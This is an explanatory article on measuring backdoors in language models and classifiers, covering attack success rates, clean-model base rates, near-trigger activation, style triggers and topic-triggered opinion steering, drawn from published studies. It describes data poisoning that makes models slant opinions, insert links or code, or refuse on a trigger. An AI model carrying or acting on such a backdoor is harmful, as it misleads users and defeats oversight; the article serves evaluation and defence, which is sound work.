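# Base Rates and False Activation in Measuring Backdoors in Generative Models

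## Why a triggered success rate needs comparisons

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a machine-learning model, intending it to appear only when the input contains a feature the attacker has chosen. The feature is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the payload, though some methods edit the model's weights directly. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, moved on to text classifiers, and now includes large language models, which answer prompts with free text.

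*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example in which a small language model is fine-tuned (trained further) to answer questions about capital cities. Some of the questions include a wrong guess. For example, a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that he thinks it is Quito. The model learns to answer Lima anyway. But some of the training questions begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the training answers to those agree with the user's guess. The finished model answers Lima unless the prompt opens with that phrase, in which case it answers Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion is the payload.

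Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model shows the payload. In Khilar's experiments, a working backdoor has an ASR near 100%.

How much an ASR means on its own depends on the payload. In part of *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the payload is a fixed sentence at the end of an answer, inviting the reader to click a link. An unpoisoned model has practically no chance of writing that sentence word for word, so if it appears on 95% of triggered prompts, poisoning is very likely the cause. Other payloads are open-ended, meaning that many different outputs count as showing them, such as a slanted opinion, code with a security hole, or compliance with a harmful request. Models with no backdoor sometimes produce these too. An ASR of 62% for a slanted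 answer would be strong evidence of a backdoor if an ordinary model gave that answer 2% of the time, but very weak evidence if an ordinary model gave it 60% of the time.

The scoring rule can turn a fixed payload into a partly open-ended one. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained chat models to give one fixed refusal sentence. They used a language model to compute how similar each answer was to that sentence, and counted any similarity above 0.65 as a success so that refusals in other words would count too. This is a sensible way to avoid missing successes, but chat assistants refuse some requests anyway, and a looser rule counts more of those refusals as successes.

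### Two models and three kinds of input

A single model's success rate on triggered prompts is not enough to tell why an open-ended payload appears in its answers. The backdoor may have caused it, the model might have produced it without any poisoning, or the poisoning may have taught the model to produce it whether or not the trigger is present.

A tester needs an unpoisoned (clean) model for comparison, ideally one that had the same training on the same data minus the poisoned examples. The tester also needs triggered inputs, untriggered inputs, and near-trigger inputs, which contain part of the trigger or something similar to it. For example, *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used the trigger phrase "tell me seriously". On a set of film-review sentences, the full phrase produced the attacker's label 99.23% of the time, and the word "seriously" alone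 produced it 20.94% of the time.

Two models and three kinds of input make six cells.

| | Triggered input | Near-trigger input | Untriggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean model** | Does the trigger text bring out the payload even where there is no backdoor? | Does similar text do so? | How often does an ordinary model show the payload anyway? |
| **Backdoored model** | How often does the payload appear when the attacker wants it? | Does the wrong trigger also work? | How often does the payload appear with no trigger at all? |

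Write R(model, input) for the share of inputs of a given kind on which a given model shows the payload. The standard measures are then:

- ASR = R(backdoored, triggered)
- Base rate on triggered inputs = R(clean, triggered)
- Base rate on untriggered inputs = R(clean, untriggered)
- Attack success rate difference (ASRD) = | R(backdoored, triggered) − R(clean, triggered) |
- Untriggered activation rate = R(backdoored, untriggered)
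- Near-trigger activation rate = R(backdoored, near-trigger)

False activation occurs when a backdoored model produces the payload on untriggered or near-trigger inputs. Some of it may just be the base rate, so the comparison with the clean model matters for these inputs too. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed the ASRD in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* after finding that some triggers also work on clean models. They take the absolute value, as above, but keeping the sign is safer because the absolute value can give the same score to a trigger that makes the payload rarer and one that makes it more common.

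Subtracting one rate from another only makes sense if both rates cover the same inputs, and published rates often do not. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues set "joy" as the target label in a task that sorts messages by emotion. They counted the ASR over all triggered test messages, including joyful ones, for which "joy" is the right answer, but they counted false activations only over messages with some other right answer. A 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned without poison had an "ASR" of 16.5%, but answered "joy" on only 2 to 3% of the near-trigger inputs. Much of this 14-point gap comes from joyful messages that the model labelled correctly, so the gap does not measure the full trigger's effect. *BITE* (2022), which describes an attack on text classifiers, avoids this problem by computing the ASR only on test inputs that do not already belong to the target label.

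When the payload is open-ended, such as insecure code, the measured rate depends heavily on how many of the prompts ask for code. A tester should therefore run the same prompts with the trigger, with the near-trigger and with neither.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker has poisoned a chat model so that it slants its answers whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and a tester has filled in five of the six cells.

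| | Triggered | Near-trigger | Untriggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean model** | 15% | not measured | 12% |
| **Backdoored model** | 62% | 41% | 20% |

The ASR is 62%. Subtracting the clean model's 15% rate on the same triggered inputs gives an ASRD of 47 points, which is the total increase that poisoning caused on triggered prompts. Part of that increase doesn't depend on the trigger, because poisoning also raised the rate on untriggered prompts from 12% to 20%.

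A tester with no clean model can still subtract the backdoored model's own untriggered rate: 62 − 20 = 42 points. This comparison is cheap, and it removes the general rise that the ASRD leaves in. What it cannot remove is the effect that the trigger phrase would have on any model. Here the phrase moves the clean model from 12% to 15%, so 3 of the 42 points would have appeared without a backdoor. (A phrase can easily do this. It may touch on a controversial topic, or it may just confuse the model.)

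The difference of differences corrects for both:

(62 − 20) − (15 − 12) = 42 − 3 = 39 points.

Grouping the terms by input rather than by model gives the same result: (62 − 15) − (20 − 12) = 47 − 8 = 39. This is how much more the trigger raises the success rate in the backdoored model than in the clean one.

The 47 figure is better for estimating harm to people whose prompts contain the trigger, since a slanted answer misleads them just as much if it comes from the general rise. To judge whether the model learned to tie the payload to the trigger, 39 is the better figure. Neither is well suited to comparing payloads with very different base rates. If the clean model had shown the payload on 90% of triggered inputs, a backdoor could have added at most 10 points, however well it worked.

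A near-trigger phrase raises the backdoored model's rate from 20% to 41%. This 21-point rise is half of the 42-point rise from the exact trigger, so the model has learned a looser rule than the attacker intended, something like "phrases of this sort". The ASR alone does not show this. The clean model's near-trigger cell is empty, so the exact share is slightly uncertain. If that rate were between 12% and 15%, correcting for it would leave 18 to 21 points out of a corrected total of 39, which is still about half.

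These corrections make the estimate less precise. With 200 independent prompts per cell, the standard error of the ASR is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 3.4 points. The difference of differences combines the sampling error of four cells, so its standard error is about 5.6 points and its 95% interval is roughly 28 to 50. Using the same prompts in every cell will usually narrow the interval, because some prompts tend to produce a slanted answer from any model, and their effect largely cancels when every cell includes them.

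### Which clean model

The 12% and 15% in the example come from one particular clean model, and a different one would have changed the results. The most convenient choice is the model before fine-tuning, which a tester can often download. But fine-tuning changes a model even when every example is harmless. It may make the model more willing to give opinions, for example, or less likely to refuse. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the model before fine-tuning slants its answers on 4% of triggered and 3% of untriggered prompts. The ASRD is now 58 points instead of 47, and the extra 11 points are an effect of ordinary training that would be wrongly attributed to the poison. The difference of differences moves much less, from 39 to 41, because a shift that affects triggered and untriggered prompts equally cancels out.

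The right comparison for measuring the poison's effect is a model with the same fine-tuning and no poison. Shen and colleagues fine-tune a clean copy of their model on the original dataset and a poisoned copy on the same dataset after adding the trigger to some sentences and changing their labels to the attacker's. The clean copy therefore trains on those sentences in their original form, with the correct labels. Leaving them out is a slightly different control, because the clean copy then trains on fewer examples. That hardly matters when 1% of the data is poisoned, but it could matter at 20%.

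Khilar's work shows that the effects of ordinary fine-tuning can look like signs of a backdoor, although it concerns a model's weights and not its behaviour. Khilar looks for the trigger by comparing a suspect model's weights with those of the base model it came from. The method ranks every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference in weights acts on it. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the comparison picked up had nothing to do with any backdoor. Scoring each token against its average over a handful of clean fine-tunes gave usable results, and Khilar reports that the method recovers nothing without this step.

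Behavioural tests also benefit from using several clean models. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed will not have exactly the same base rate, so a tester with a single clean model cannot tell a 3-point effect from chance variation between runs. Someone auditing a downloaded model seldom has the data needed to train clean versions of it, and may have to compare it with the base model or with other people's fine-tunes of that base. The ASRD then mixes the effect of the poison with the effect of everything else in the fine-tuning, so the difference of differences is more trustworthy.

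### Why clean accuracy is not enough

Reports on backdoors commonly pair the ASR with clean accuracy, the model's performance at its ordinary task on untriggered inputs. *BITE* uses clean accuracy to measure how stealthy the attack is at the model level, on the grounds that a backdoored model should behave like a benign one on clean inputs.

When a classifier's payload is a wrong label, every activation on an untriggered input is an error, so clean accuracy does limit the untriggered activation rate. If accuracy is A and a share q of the test inputs belong outside the target label, the rate on those inputs is at most (1 − A)/q. With 93% accuracy and half the inputs outside the target label, the limit is 14%. In Khilar's capital-city task, the payload is also a wrong answer, namely agreement with a wrong guess. Clean accuracy is about 88%, so the model can show the payload on at most about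 12% of the untriggered test prompts. The true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12%, because the accuracy figure does not separate this agreement from other mistakes.

When the payload is open-ended, clean accuracy does not even set an upper limit on how often the payload appears without the trigger. Code can pass every functional test and still have a security hole, and a slanted answer can be factually correct. Often the accuracy test does not use the relevant kind of input. Huang and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of their instruction-following models with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A model could add the link to one in five of its everyday answers without changing its MMLU score.

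Clean accuracy also doesn't show how a model responds to near-triggers, and this is true of classifiers too. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) backdoored a film-review classifier, using as the trigger a full sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema the weekend before. Clean accuracy was 93.41%, against 93.46% for the clean model. The full sentence had an ASR of 95.97%, but its opening alone, "I have watched this movie with my friends", which many ordinary reviewers might write, produced the attacker's label 94.41% of the time. The clean model gave that label on 6.90% of the same inputs. Huang and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model, trained with 1% poisoned data, scored 93.63% on the emotion task, against 92.47% for the unpoisoned version, yet one of its two trigger words alone set off the payload on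 39% of inputs.

Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, have a sharper check for classifiers. They compute the share of untriggered inputs on which the backdoored model gives the same label as a reference model that has seen only clean examples:

agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[backdoored(x) = clean(x)]

where n is the number of untriggered inputs x, and the bracket counts 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. This catches a model that has swapped one set of errors for another without losing accuracy. It does not carry over directly to free text, since two language models rarely write the same answer twice. There a tester has to compare how often the payload appears in each model's answers.

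The remedy is to run the payload test on untriggered inputs too and report the result next to the accuracy. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which studies backdoors that make a model leak data through its software tools, does this with 5,000 general-purpose queries that lack the trigger. The payload appeared on 0.8 to 1.2% of these queries for one-word triggers and on at most 0.3% for longer ones. The paper also measures conversational quality separately, since neither result can be inferred from the other. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of that quality, fell by less than 1% relative to the original models.

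### Names that clash

Filling in the six cells from published papers is also difficult because the papers use the same names for different cells. Yang and colleagues introduced the "false triggered rate" for activation on parts of the trigger. Huang and colleagues use the name in much the same sense, but also include inputs that contain the trigger words in the wrong places. In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) use it for the payload's frequency on clean input, with no part of the trigger present. "False positive rate" also has more than one meaning. In the data-leak study it means activation on general queries. In *ConfGuard* (2025), which is about a method for detecting backdoors, it means the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags. This is a property of the detector and does not measure how often the model shows its payload.

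| Name in the paper | Where | What it counts | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| False triggered rate | Yang and colleagues | Payload on parts of the trigger | Near-trigger activation rate |
| False triggered rate | Huang and colleagues | Payload on partial or misplaced triggers | Near-trigger activation rate |
| False trigger rate | Tong and colleagues | Payload on one half of a two-part trigger | Near-trigger activation rate |
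| False triggered rate | Qiu and colleagues | Payload on clean input | Untriggered activation rate |
| False positive rate | *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | Payload on general queries | Untriggered activation rate |
| False positive rate | *ConfGuard* | Clean inputs that a detector flags | None |
| Clean accuracy | *BITE* | Correct labels on clean inputs | Clean accuracy |
| Clean accuracy | Tong and colleagues | Clean inputs without the payload | 100% minus the untriggered activation rate |

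Papers that agree on a metric's name and meaning may still calculate it differently. Yang and colleagues define the rate for a whole trigger as an average over its parts, but in practice they average over a few parts that people might plausibly write. For the cinema sentence, they tried three parts, with rates of 94.41%, 92.65% and 39.59%. The average is about 76%, well below the rates for the two more natural fragments. Huang and colleagues report a separate rate for each kind of partial or misplaced trigger.

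Tong and colleagues' use of "clean accuracy" is the easiest to misread, because the term usually means accuracy at a task on clean inputs. They use it for the share of conversations without a trigger in which the model does not give the attacker's refusal. Their trigger has two parts, one in each of two user messages. For one version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, poisoned at 5% with rare words as triggers, they report a clean accuracy of 64.47%, which means the model gave the refusal in 35.53% of conversations with no trigger. It did so in 38.32% and 37.75% of conversations with one half of the trigger or the other, and in 74.98% with the full trigger. Each half raised the refusal rate by only two or three points above the untriggered rate, so the main problem is that the model refuses far too often whatever the input. Without the untriggered rate for comparison, a reader could mistake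 this for a backdoor that activates on half its trigger.

The main results have no row for a model without poison, so they don't directly show whether an ordinary Llama would refuse 35.53% of the time. But when the same researchers poisoned the same base model at the same rate with a different kind of trigger, found by automated search, it gave the refusal on only 0.04% of untriggered conversations. The test conversations evidently prompt few refusals on their own, so most of the 35.53% is probably false activation rather than base rate.

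## Style triggers that also work on clean models

Some attackers use a writing style as the trigger, such as that of the Bible or romantic poetry. To set off the backdoor, the attacker has a language model rewrite the whole input in that style. The result reads more naturally than a sentence with a nonsense word added, so people and automatic filters are less likely to notice it. But rewriting changes much more of the text than adding a word does, and those changes may affect a model that has no backdoor.

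Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, introduced style triggers for text classifiers. They rewrote some of the training examples in a chosen style, gave them the label they wanted the model to produce (the target label), and trained the model on the mixture. For film reviews, they used the Bible style as the trigger and "positive" as the target label. Their backdoored version of BERT, a small language model then standard for classification, classified 94.70% of the rewritten negative reviews as positive. They also trained clean models but did not report how often those models classified the same rewritten reviews as positive.

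Another experiment in the same paper suggests that this rate could be high. Qi and colleagues tried to fool clean models just by rewriting reviews in five styles, with a limit of 50 queries to the model per review. For 91.47% of the reviews, they found a rewrite that clean BERT got wrong.

### Two models on the same rewritten text

Shen and colleagues set out to measure the missing rate. For each attack they ran their clean and poisoned models on the same triggered test set. They tested four styles, as well as a syntactic trigger, which paraphrases each sentence to fit a set grammatical pattern. For comparison they included an older attack that inserts a fixed word. These are four of their results for BERT, with two columns of differences worked out from them:

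| Trigger | Task | Clean model | Poisoned model | ASRD | Share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style | Hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 points | 13% |
| Poetry style | Film reviews | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 points | 68% |
| Syntactic pattern | Film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points | 98% |
| Inserted word | Film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points | 100% |

All four attacks look strong when measured only on the poisoned model. But on hate speech, where the attacker wants the model to pass hateful posts as harmless, poisoning added only 1.49 points to the success rate of poetry rewriting on a clean model. Shen and colleagues tried 36 combinations of style, model and dataset, and the success rate on the clean model never fell below 79%.

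The syntactic trigger was less consistent. Clean BERT gave the target label to 25.46% of the paraphrased film reviews, but to only 6.02% of paraphrased news items and 3.76% of paraphrased tweets in a test of offensive language. A tester therefore can't assume that a trigger's base rate on one task holds on another.

The 8.92% for the inserted word is probably ordinary error, because Qi and colleagues' clean BERT got about 8% of film reviews wrong with no trigger present.

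Shen and colleagues considered an attack's power significantly overestimated whenever the trigger's success rate on the clean model was more than a quarter of its rate on the poisoned model. They gave no reason for choosing a quarter, and the rule can mislead. The syntactic trigger on film reviews just exceeds this threshold, at 26%, although poisoning raised its success rate by 73 percentage points.

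### How much the poison could have added

For poetry on hate speech, the clean model's high base rate left room for an ASRD of 11.45 points at most, so a low figure was certain before anyone trained the poisoned model. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the increase by the room available:

share of remaining room = (poisoned − clean) / (100 − clean)

For poetry on hate speech, poisoning achieved (90.04 − 88.55) / (100 − 88.55) = 1.49 / 11.45, or only about 13% of the possible increase in attack success. For the same style on film reviews, it achieved 68%, a much better result for the attacker than an ASRD of 14 points suggests.

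The two measures can rank attacks differently. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) describes an attack on image classifiers in which the trigger is a faint pattern, computed to push an image towards the target label. Such a pattern might fool any classifier, so the paper includes success rates for a clean one. When one neural network computed the pattern, the attack's success rate was 40.89% on the clean classifier and 81.57% on the poisoned one. When another network computed it, the rates were 75.52% and 96.52%. The first attack has the larger ASRD (41 points against 21), but the second has the larger share of remaining room (86% against 69%).

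The share is accurate only if the poisoned model succeeds on every input where the clean model already gave the target label, and Shen and colleagues' totals don't show whether it does. On hate speech, the poisoned model might have succeeded on the same 88.55% of posts as the clean model, plus another 1.49%. Or it might have succeeded on all of the 11.45% where the clean model failed, and failed on about 10% where the clean model succeeded. Either way, the total is 90.04%, so poisoning could have flipped anywhere from 13% to 100% of the posts where the clean model failed. Recording both models' answers to each post would show the actual share.

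Small measurement errors also change the share more when there is little room for the rate to rise. If the poisoned rate on hate speech had been one point higher, the share would have risen from 13% to 22%.

Because the ASRD is an absolute value, it doesn't show when poisoning lowers the payload rate. The share of remaining room also doesn't measure a fall well. Suppose a clean model shows the payload on 60% of triggered inputs and a poisoned model on 40%. The share is −50%, because it divides the 20-point fall by the 40 points the rate could have risen, not the 60 points it could have fallen. It is clearer to say that poisoning cut the payload rate by a third.

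### Why rewriting can change a clean model's answer

Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the high rates on clean models. One is that rewritten text may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model handles it badly. Using a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, they classed 21.1% of the poetry versions of the film reviews as outside the training distribution. Even if the clean model had labelled all of these positive, they would account for only 21 of its 79 percentage points. Unfamiliar text alone also doesn't explain why the errors favor the attacker's label, since a model guessing between two labels would choose that one about half the time.

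The other reason is that rewriting may change the right answer. If rewriting turns a negative review into praise, a model that calls it positive is correct, but the result still counts as a success for the attack. Shen and colleagues used an automatic method to find likely cases, then read them. One of their examples is "this is the great work of polanski", which is plainly positive. They print four such sentences but do not estimate how common such cases are.

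In Qi and colleagues' study of rewriting alone, annotators judged that only 49.5% of 200 rewrites that had fooled a clean model kept the original sentiment. The model's answer may therefore have been right in about half of these apparent successes. The proportion of all rewrites that change the sentiment is probably lower, because a search for rewrites that change the model's answer tends to select those that change the meaning.

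An attacker or tester can try to keep the change of style from altering a text's true label. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) used a language model to produce its triggered film reviews and told it to make each one negative as well as putting it in the chosen style. *BITE* separately measures whether the trigger preserves the true label. Such checks are worth reporting next to the ASRD because the clean model's rate does not show whether the model was fooled or read the new text correctly.

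### Doubts about the measured base rates

Later work supports some of Shen and colleagues' rates and conflicts with others. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, also ran clean BERT on triggered inputs. On film reviews, inserted words had a success rate of 9.0%, close to Shen and colleagues' 8.92%. The syntactic trigger succeeded 16.9% of the time, which is lower than Shen and colleagues' 25.46% but about twice the model's ordinary error rate. He and colleagues used "negative" as the target label, so the syntactic trigger's effect is not limited to one direction.

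He and colleagues' result for offensive tweets is very different. Clean BERT gave the target label to 59.0% of the paraphrased tweets, against Shen and colleagues' 3.76%. He and colleagues' target label was "not offensive", so every offensive tweet that the model missed counted as a success for the attacker. The model also missed 32.6% of the tweets when irrelevant words were inserted instead of paraphrasing, so paraphrasing may account for only about 26 of the 59 percentage points. Shen and colleagues do not state which label they targeted in this task, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

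He and colleagues wanted the attack success rates of clean models as a rough lower bound for judging defences. After they removed suspicious examples from the training data, the syntactic attack on offensive tweets had a success rate of 59.3%. A model trained without any poisoned data has a rate of 59.0%, so the 59.3% does not show that the defence failed.

Another way to handle ordinary errors is to exclude them from the count. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) measures an attack's success only on inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This would exclude an offensive tweet that the model always misses, but not one that it catches in the original wording and misses after any paraphrase, with or without a backdoor. A comparison with a clean model is therefore still needed.

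The rates for style triggers are the most doubtful. Shen et al. report that clean BERT classified 79.98% of Bible-style negative reviews as positive. You et al. used Qi et al.'s Bible-style method on the same dataset with the same target label, and poisoned 1% of the training data for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The attack succeeded on only 19.1% of reviews. They also adjusted the capitalization and spacing of the rewritten reviews to match the originals, which may have lowered the rate. Still, it would be strange for a clean model to give the attacker's label about four times as often as a poisoned one.

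Shen and colleagues report that clean BERT labelled 86.78% of news items as world news after a single rewrite in the style of song lyrics. If the four topics in the dataset are equally common, the rewrite would have produced a wrong answer on about 65% of all items. Qi and colleagues' success rate on the same dataset was only 58.36%, although they could try many rewrites in five styles and counted any wrong topic as a success.

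One possible explanation is that the clean rates for style triggers are the share of rewritten texts that the model labelled correctly. In a task with two labels, that share and the share given the attacker's label add up to 100%, so 79.98% would become 20.02%, close to You and colleagues' 19.1%. This is a guess that nothing in the paper confirms. If it is right, the base rate for poetry on film reviews is 20.55% instead of 79.45%, and poisoning closed 92% instead of 68% of the gap between the base rate and 100%.

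All nine of Shen and colleagues' poisoned rates for the Bible style match Qi and colleagues' published rates to the second decimal place, so they may not be new measurements. If the clean and poisoned models were not tested on the same rewrites, subtracting one rate from the other is less reliable. A later table in Shen and colleagues' paper repeats the Bible style's ASRDs for the other three styles, so the differences given here are calculated from the original rates. The evidence that a syntactic trigger can affect a clean model is fairly good, since two groups found this on film reviews. The claim that style triggers succeed about 80% of the time on clean models needs replication.

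### Does the cause matter to an attacker?

An attacker whose hateful posts get past a filter 90% of the time has little reason to care whether the poisoning or the style rewriting got them through. On this view, the raw success rate is the right measure, and subtracting the clean model's rate understates the danger.

Shen and colleagues accept that an attack may work both through poisoning and by fooling clean models, but they object to attributing all of its success to a backdoor. If its creators present it as a general way to fool models, they should compare it with the best adversarial attacks, which alter inputs to fool unpoisoned models. An attack that combines poisoning with adversarial rewriting ought to beat either method alone.

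The cause matters to a defender because removing poisoned examples from the training data will not fix failures that also occur in a clean model. The comparison also shows how much an attacker gains from the extra work of poisoning. In Qi and colleagues' experiments with BERT, rewriting alone succeeded on 91.47% of film reviews, 51.25% of hate-speech examples and 58.36% of news items. The style backdoor reached 94.70%, 90.67% and 97.64%. These rates are not strictly comparable, because rewriting alone could use up to 50 queries and aim for any wrong label, while the backdoor had one attempt and needed a particular label. The backdoor's stricter conditions make its advantage more impressive, especially on hate speech and news.

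### When the trigger changes the request

The same comparison applies to models that write free text, but its usefulness depends on the payload. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add a fixed sentence advertising a website when part of the input was in a certain style. On tasks the attack had not been prepared for, the Bible style had an ASR of at least 97.0% on every model, with false positives on at most 2.5% of inputs. The clean model's base rate hardly matters here because the payload is a fixed sentence.

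Rewriting a prompt can change what the user is asking for, just as rewriting a review can change its sentiment. This would matter a great deal if the payload were open-ended. Wei and colleagues told their rewriting model to preserve the meaning, but one of their examples shows how hard that is. The original question was what kind of data structure can represent a relationship between entities in a database. The version in their "structure" style is an instruction to identify a data structure, assess whether it can represent the relationship, and confirm its use. A clean model might well answer the original with a short explanation and the rewritten version with a procedure.

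Suppose the payload is insecure code and the trigger is an informal style. A careful request for a login page might include a requirement to check all user input, and an informal rewrite might drop it. A clean model would then write insecure code more often, and a tester who looked only at the backdoored model would attribute the whole increase to the backdoor.

Running a clean model on the rewritten prompts measures this effect but doesn't show whether the style or the missing requirement causes it. To find out, the tester can write a third version of each prompt that keeps the original style but omits the requirement. If the clean model's code is equally insecure in response to this version and the informal one, the missing requirement explains the effect. If only the informal version makes the code worse, the style itself affects the clean model. The tester should also run the backdoored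 model on all three versions, since it may have learned to respond to the missing requirement instead of the style.

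## Steered opinions and inserted mentions

A trigger can also be a topic, so that a backdoor activates whenever a user asks about a certain politician or company. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer questions on a chosen topic as though the user had added an instruction to be subtly more negative or positive about it. They call this hidden instruction a virtual prompt.

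Yan and colleagues ran their main experiments on Alpaca, a chat model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters and 52,000 training examples. They replaced 1% of those examples with questions on the topic and slanted answers. A stronger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, wrote the answers with the instruction in its prompt. The researchers then asked the trained model 200 new questions on the topic, and ChatGPT scored the attitude of each answer from −5 to +5. Scores below zero counted as negative and scores above zero as positive.

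They compared the backdoored model with the original Alpaca and with a matched clean model trained on the same topic questions with ordinary answers. They also gave the instruction openly to the original Alpaca and to text-davinci-003, the "teacher" in this table.

| Payload | Original Alpaca | Matched clean model | Backdoored model | Alpaca, told openly | Teacher, told openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
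| Negative on Joe Biden | 0.0% | 0.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| Negative on OpenAI | 6.0% | 4.0% | 72.0% | 21.0% | 76.5% |
| Negative on abortion | 10.0% | 8.5% | 32.0% | 25.5% | 34.0% |
| Positive on Joe Biden | 82.5% | 78.0% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 98.0% |
| Positive on OpenAI | 82.0% | 86.5% | 97.0% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Positive on abortion | 35.5% | 34.5% | 73.0% | 61.5% | 83.5% |

### What subtraction does to the ranking

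The matched clean model's rates run from 0.5% to 86.5%, so the raw success rates of the six attacks are not comparable. The attack that makes the model positive about OpenAI has the highest raw rate, 97%, but the smallest rise over the matched clean model's rate, 10.5 points. The attack that makes the model negative about OpenAI is fourth by raw rate and has the largest rise, 68 points.

Subtracting the baseline leaves the order of the three negative attacks unchanged but reverses the order of the three positive ones. Abortion rises by 38.5 points, Biden by 15 and OpenAI by 10.5. The order of Biden and OpenAI depends on which clean model is used, because with the original Alpaca as the baseline, OpenAI rises by 15 points and Biden by 10.5. The two clean models differ by 4.5 points on each of these topics. With 200 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points if the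 samples are independent, so the data don't show which of the two attacks added more.

Dividing each rise by the room available gives 78% for OpenAI, 68% for Biden and 59% for abortion, the same order as the raw rises. This calculation assumes that a perfect attack would reach 100%, which is doubtful here because a negative answer to some of the questions would be a poor one. Yan and colleagues point out that some of their questions ask for plain facts, such as whom Biden served under as vice president, and others ask for his achievements.

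The teacher's rate when openly told to slant its answers is a more realistic ceiling. The negative attack on abortion reached 32%, close to the teacher's 34%. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to steer because models have read so much about it before fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new subject. Another possible reason is that fewer of the abortion questions leave room for a subtle slant. The backdoored model learned from the teacher's slanted answers, so if only about a third of those were negative, a rate of 32% would mean that it had picked up nearly all of their slant.

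Sometimes most of the raw rate is base rate. Yan and colleagues repeated the negative attacks using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The backdoored 7-billion-parameter model was negative about abortion in 16% of its answers, and its clean counterpart in 12.5%. With 200 questions, chance could easily produce that gap. At 65 billion parameters the rates were 28% and 15.5%, which is better evidence of an effect.

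### Contrast topics

Untriggered comparisons are harder to construct when the trigger is a topic. A tester can delete a trigger phrase without changing the rest of a question, but removing Joe Biden from a question about his health care plan makes it a different question. Yan and colleagues therefore used contrast instructions, which are the same types of request about other topics. They chose nine contrast topics for each negative attack and had ChatGPT write 200 instructions for each. The topics closest to the trigger serve as near-trigger inputs that resemble it in meaning but not in spelling.

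These are some of the results, with the original Alpaca as the clean model:

| Attack topic | Topic of the questions | Clean model, negative | Backdoored model, negative | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | +44.5 |
| Joe Biden | Kamala Harris | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |
| Joe Biden | Donald Trump | 35.5% | 36.0% | +0.5 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | +66.0 |
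| OpenAI | DeepMind | 6.2% | 11.5% | +5.3 |
| OpenAI | Anthropic | 14.4% | 15.4% | +1.0 |
| Abortion | Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | +22.0 |
| Abortion | Euthanasia | 7.3% | 10.2% | +2.9 |
| Abortion | Censorship | 52.2% | 54.6% | +2.4 |

Without the clean column, these results would be badly misleading, because almost all of the negativity about topics the backdoors don't target is base rate. The model with the Biden backdoor is negative about Trump 36% of the time, which could be mistaken for a backdoor that has spread to other presidents. The model with the abortion backdoor is negative about censorship more often than about abortion.

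A tester therefore needs the clean model more when the trigger is a topic than when it is a phrase. A tester can ask the backdoored model the same questions with and without a phrase, but a topic has to be compared with another topic, and the result depends on which one the tester picks. Subtracting the backdoored model's rate for Trump from its rate for Biden leaves 8.5 points, while subtracting its rate for Harris leaves 43. The difference of differences, which also subtracts the clean model's difference between the same two topics, is 44 points with Trump and 43 with Harris.

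The backdoors were quite narrow. The average change over nine contrast topics was 0.3 points for the Biden attack, 0.4 for abortion and 1.4 for OpenAI. The OpenAI attack shows some signs of spreading, since the rate rose on seven of the nine topics and fell on none. The largest rise, 5.3 points for DeepMind, has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so it is suggestive at most.

Yan and colleagues ranked the contrast topics by closeness to the attack topic, using a language model's numerical representations of their names, and found that closer topics tended to change slightly more. The ranking is rough, though, since it places Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, almost exactly as far from OpenAI as Toyota. The contrast topics are also all separate subjects with their own names. Questions about the 2020 American election that never name Biden, or that mention him only in passing, would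 be harder cases because it is unclear whether the trigger covers them.

Yan and colleagues also built a backdoor that inserts a fixed line of code into Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems. Clean models never wrote the line in the Python test, so the 3.0% on Java problems is almost certainly false activation.

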